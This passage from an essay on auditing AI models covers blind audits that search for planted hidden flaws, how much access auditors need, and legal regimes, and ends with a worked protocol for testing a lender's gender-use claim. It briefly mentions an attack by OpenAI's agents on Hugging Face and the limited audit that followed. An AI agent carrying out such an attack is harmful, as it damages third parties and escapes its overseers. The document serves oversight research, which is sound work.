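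Liu and Yang ran a larger exercise in 2026, with simpler models and an AI auditor, GPT-6 Astra. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits of flawed models, but its three audits of each model always agreed, so the evidence effectively comes from 24 models. The instructions also named the three kinds of flaw to look for, and a simple script written to detect them found all 24 flaws. On the clean models, the AI listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits. A developer with a sound model could therefore dismiss a long list of findings as false alarms, but a developer could also try to dismiss a real problem this way.

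An auditor's instructions partly determine how many false alarms it raises. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tells a blind AI auditor that the model may have no hidden behaviour, but also tells it to commit to the most likely hidden behaviour "even if the evidence is weak". This instruction should increase both correct findings and false accusations. An audit plan should therefore state how much evidence a verdict of "flawed" requires, and blind exercises should include harmless models as well as models with flaws planted in several ways.

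### How much access an auditor needs

In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that querying a model can reveal failures but can't rule them out. Their example is a chatbot that might flatter users by adapting to their politics. They argued that if a classifier couldn't tell from the model's activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against such flattery than any number of sample conversations. This comparison seems right, although a classifier can also fail because it is too simple.

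*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues for starting with queries. They carry less risk for the developer, work for any kind of model, and show how the system would behave in practice. The last point assumes that the answers come from the system in use.

Goyal and colleagues simulated developers who answer a query about one applicant with the model's real response to a similar applicant who got the opposite decision. An auditor who saw only the decisions could do no better than chance, however many queries they made. On the same measure used for the lie detectors, the average rose from 0.50 to about 0.69 when auditors had the model's raw scores and all its internal layers. That is a real improvement, but an auditor would still miss a lot.

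Access mattered less in their other two experiments. When estimating the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, auditors typically reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 with more queries and by only 0.01 to 0.03 with more access, because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs. For lies of a familiar kind, nearly all the benefit of access came from the layer closest to the output. With that layer, 100 example conversations gave a score of 0.92, while 3,000 conversations without it gave 0.90. Using that layer with 3,000 conversations gave 0.98.

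Two other results support this pattern. Liu and Yang found that seeing the weights barely improved the AI auditor's description of two neural networks. The most successful tool in the tests by Sheshadri and colleagues needed no access to the model's internals. So the access an auditor needs depends on the claim. Queries may be enough to check a claim about decisions, if the auditor can be sure where the answers come from. An auditor needs the weights to check a claim about a mechanism, and the development record to check a claim about how the developer selected the model.

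Developers object that deeper access could leak their models and trade secrets. Casper and colleagues offer three kinds of protection:

- An interface could let auditors run tests on the internals without copying the weights. Some results could still allow someone to reconstruct the weights, so developers need a way to dispute particular requests.
- Auditors could work in secure rooms on the developer's premises, much as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear sites.
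- Contracts and laws could punish leaks and conflicts of interest, as they do in financial auditing.

They also point out that AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers, who may take more secrets with them than an auditor would. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which people used ordinary query access to extract training data and copy a model's abilities. A fair assessment therefore compares the risks of deeper access with the risks that the developer already accepts from customers.

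The objection about cost is harder to answer, because on-site work is expensive and few people can do it. Goyal and colleagues suggest negotiating over access, data and computing power together, since more of one can sometimes make up for less of another. Their results support this for fairness gaps, but not for detecting false answers, where an auditor who sees only decisions can't make up for limited access with more queries.

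### Laws and pledges

The external investigation of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face shows how far an audit can fall short of these designs when no law sets its terms. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could address only seven questions agreed beforehand, and they couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Agreeing the questions in advance stops either side from changing them later, but it gives the company a say in what the auditor investigates. The right to remove information lets the company choose what to leave out after it has seen the findings.

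California's SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the attack. Goyal and colleagues explain that the law covers only "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The law therefore wouldn't normally require a developer to disclose a candidate that failed an internal test. Goyal and colleagues also mention the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026 that would require audits of frontier AI companies.

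New York City's law on automated hiring tools, enforced since July 2023, requires bias audits. The city's rules prescribe how to compare selection rates between groups, so an employer can't pick a more flattering measure. But the audits cover a tool's outcomes, not explanations of how it works, and the employer still hires the auditor.

Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act allow the European Commission to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and to evaluate the models itself or through independent experts, with access that can extend to source code. An expert with these powers could choose the tests and ask about rejected candidates. But the two articles don't themselves require developers to log every candidate, so the records an expert would need may not exist.

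Voluntary pledges may give auditors a closer view. In September 2026, the news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match this. An embedded evaluator could watch candidates fail, which would be a better check on the log than reading it a year later. But in October, Reuters described a fight over what such reviews would make public. If the company decides what the evaluator can publish, it can still hide failed candidates from everyone except the evaluator.

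Goyal and colleagues present this as a choice between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and many outside auditors with more independence but less access. An audit could also use both, with embedded evaluators confirming that the log is complete and outside auditors running the tests.

### A worked protocol

Suppose a lender says that its loan model does not use gender. The application form asks for gender, and the model receives the answer along with income, occupation and other information. An auditor could test this claim as follows.

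1. **Define the claim.** The lender and the auditor agree on two tests. For direct use, switching the gender on an application should change fewer than 0.1% of decisions, and should change the model's score by less than 0.1 points on average. For indirect use, removing what the model has inferred about gender should change fewer than 1% of decisions.

2. **Commit.** The lender sends hashes of the weights, the data-processing code and the approval cut-off, and hands over its log. The log lists seven candidates, two of which failed an internal fairness test. The auditor checks it against the lender's computing bills and sends back a hash of the test code.

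3. **Draw the cases.** Using a jointly drawn seed, the auditor picks 3,000 of the past year's applications at random. The lender doesn't learn which ones until the tests are over.

4. **Test direct use.** The auditor switches the gender on each application, and no decision changes. If the true rate were 0.1%, this would happen only 5% of the time. But suppose the model took one point off every woman's score, and only 0.05% of applicants were close enough to the cut-off for that to matter. There would then be a 22% chance of seeing no changed decisions in 3,000 cases, whereas the scores would reveal the difference at once. Here the scores don't change either.

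5. **Test indirect use.** The auditor trains a probe to predict gender from the model's activations on applications with the gender field left blank. Removing the direction that the probe finds changes 4% of decisions. As a null test, the auditor repeats this with 20 probes trained on shuffled genders, and none of them changes more than 0.3%. The model fails this test. It relies on information that is related to gender, which might be occupation or working hours.

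6. **Set terms for another attempt.** The lender may retrain the model and try again, but the auditor draws new applications and logs the failure. With three attempts at the direct test, a model that changes exactly 0.1% of decisions would have a 14% chance of passing at least once. To keep that chance at 5%, the auditor needs about 4,100 applications per attempt instead of 3,000.

7. **Check the deployed model.** In this case the lender decides to keep the model and narrow its claim. The auditor recomputes the hashes on the lender's live system and sends 200 test applications through the ordinary website to confirm that the scores match.

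8. **Report.** The auditor publishes the agreed tests, both results, the number of candidates and failures, and any departures from the plan. The lender can correct factual errors and ask the auditor to withhold personal data, but can't remove a result.

The report says that switching the gender field changed none of 3,000 decisions, and that the model relies on other information related to gender, which the audit did not identify. The lender had wanted it to say that the model "does not use gender". The report limits these results to one model and to applications like those of the past year. A claim about the lender's training process would need repeated training runs, for example with 20 jointly drawn seeds and every result reported.
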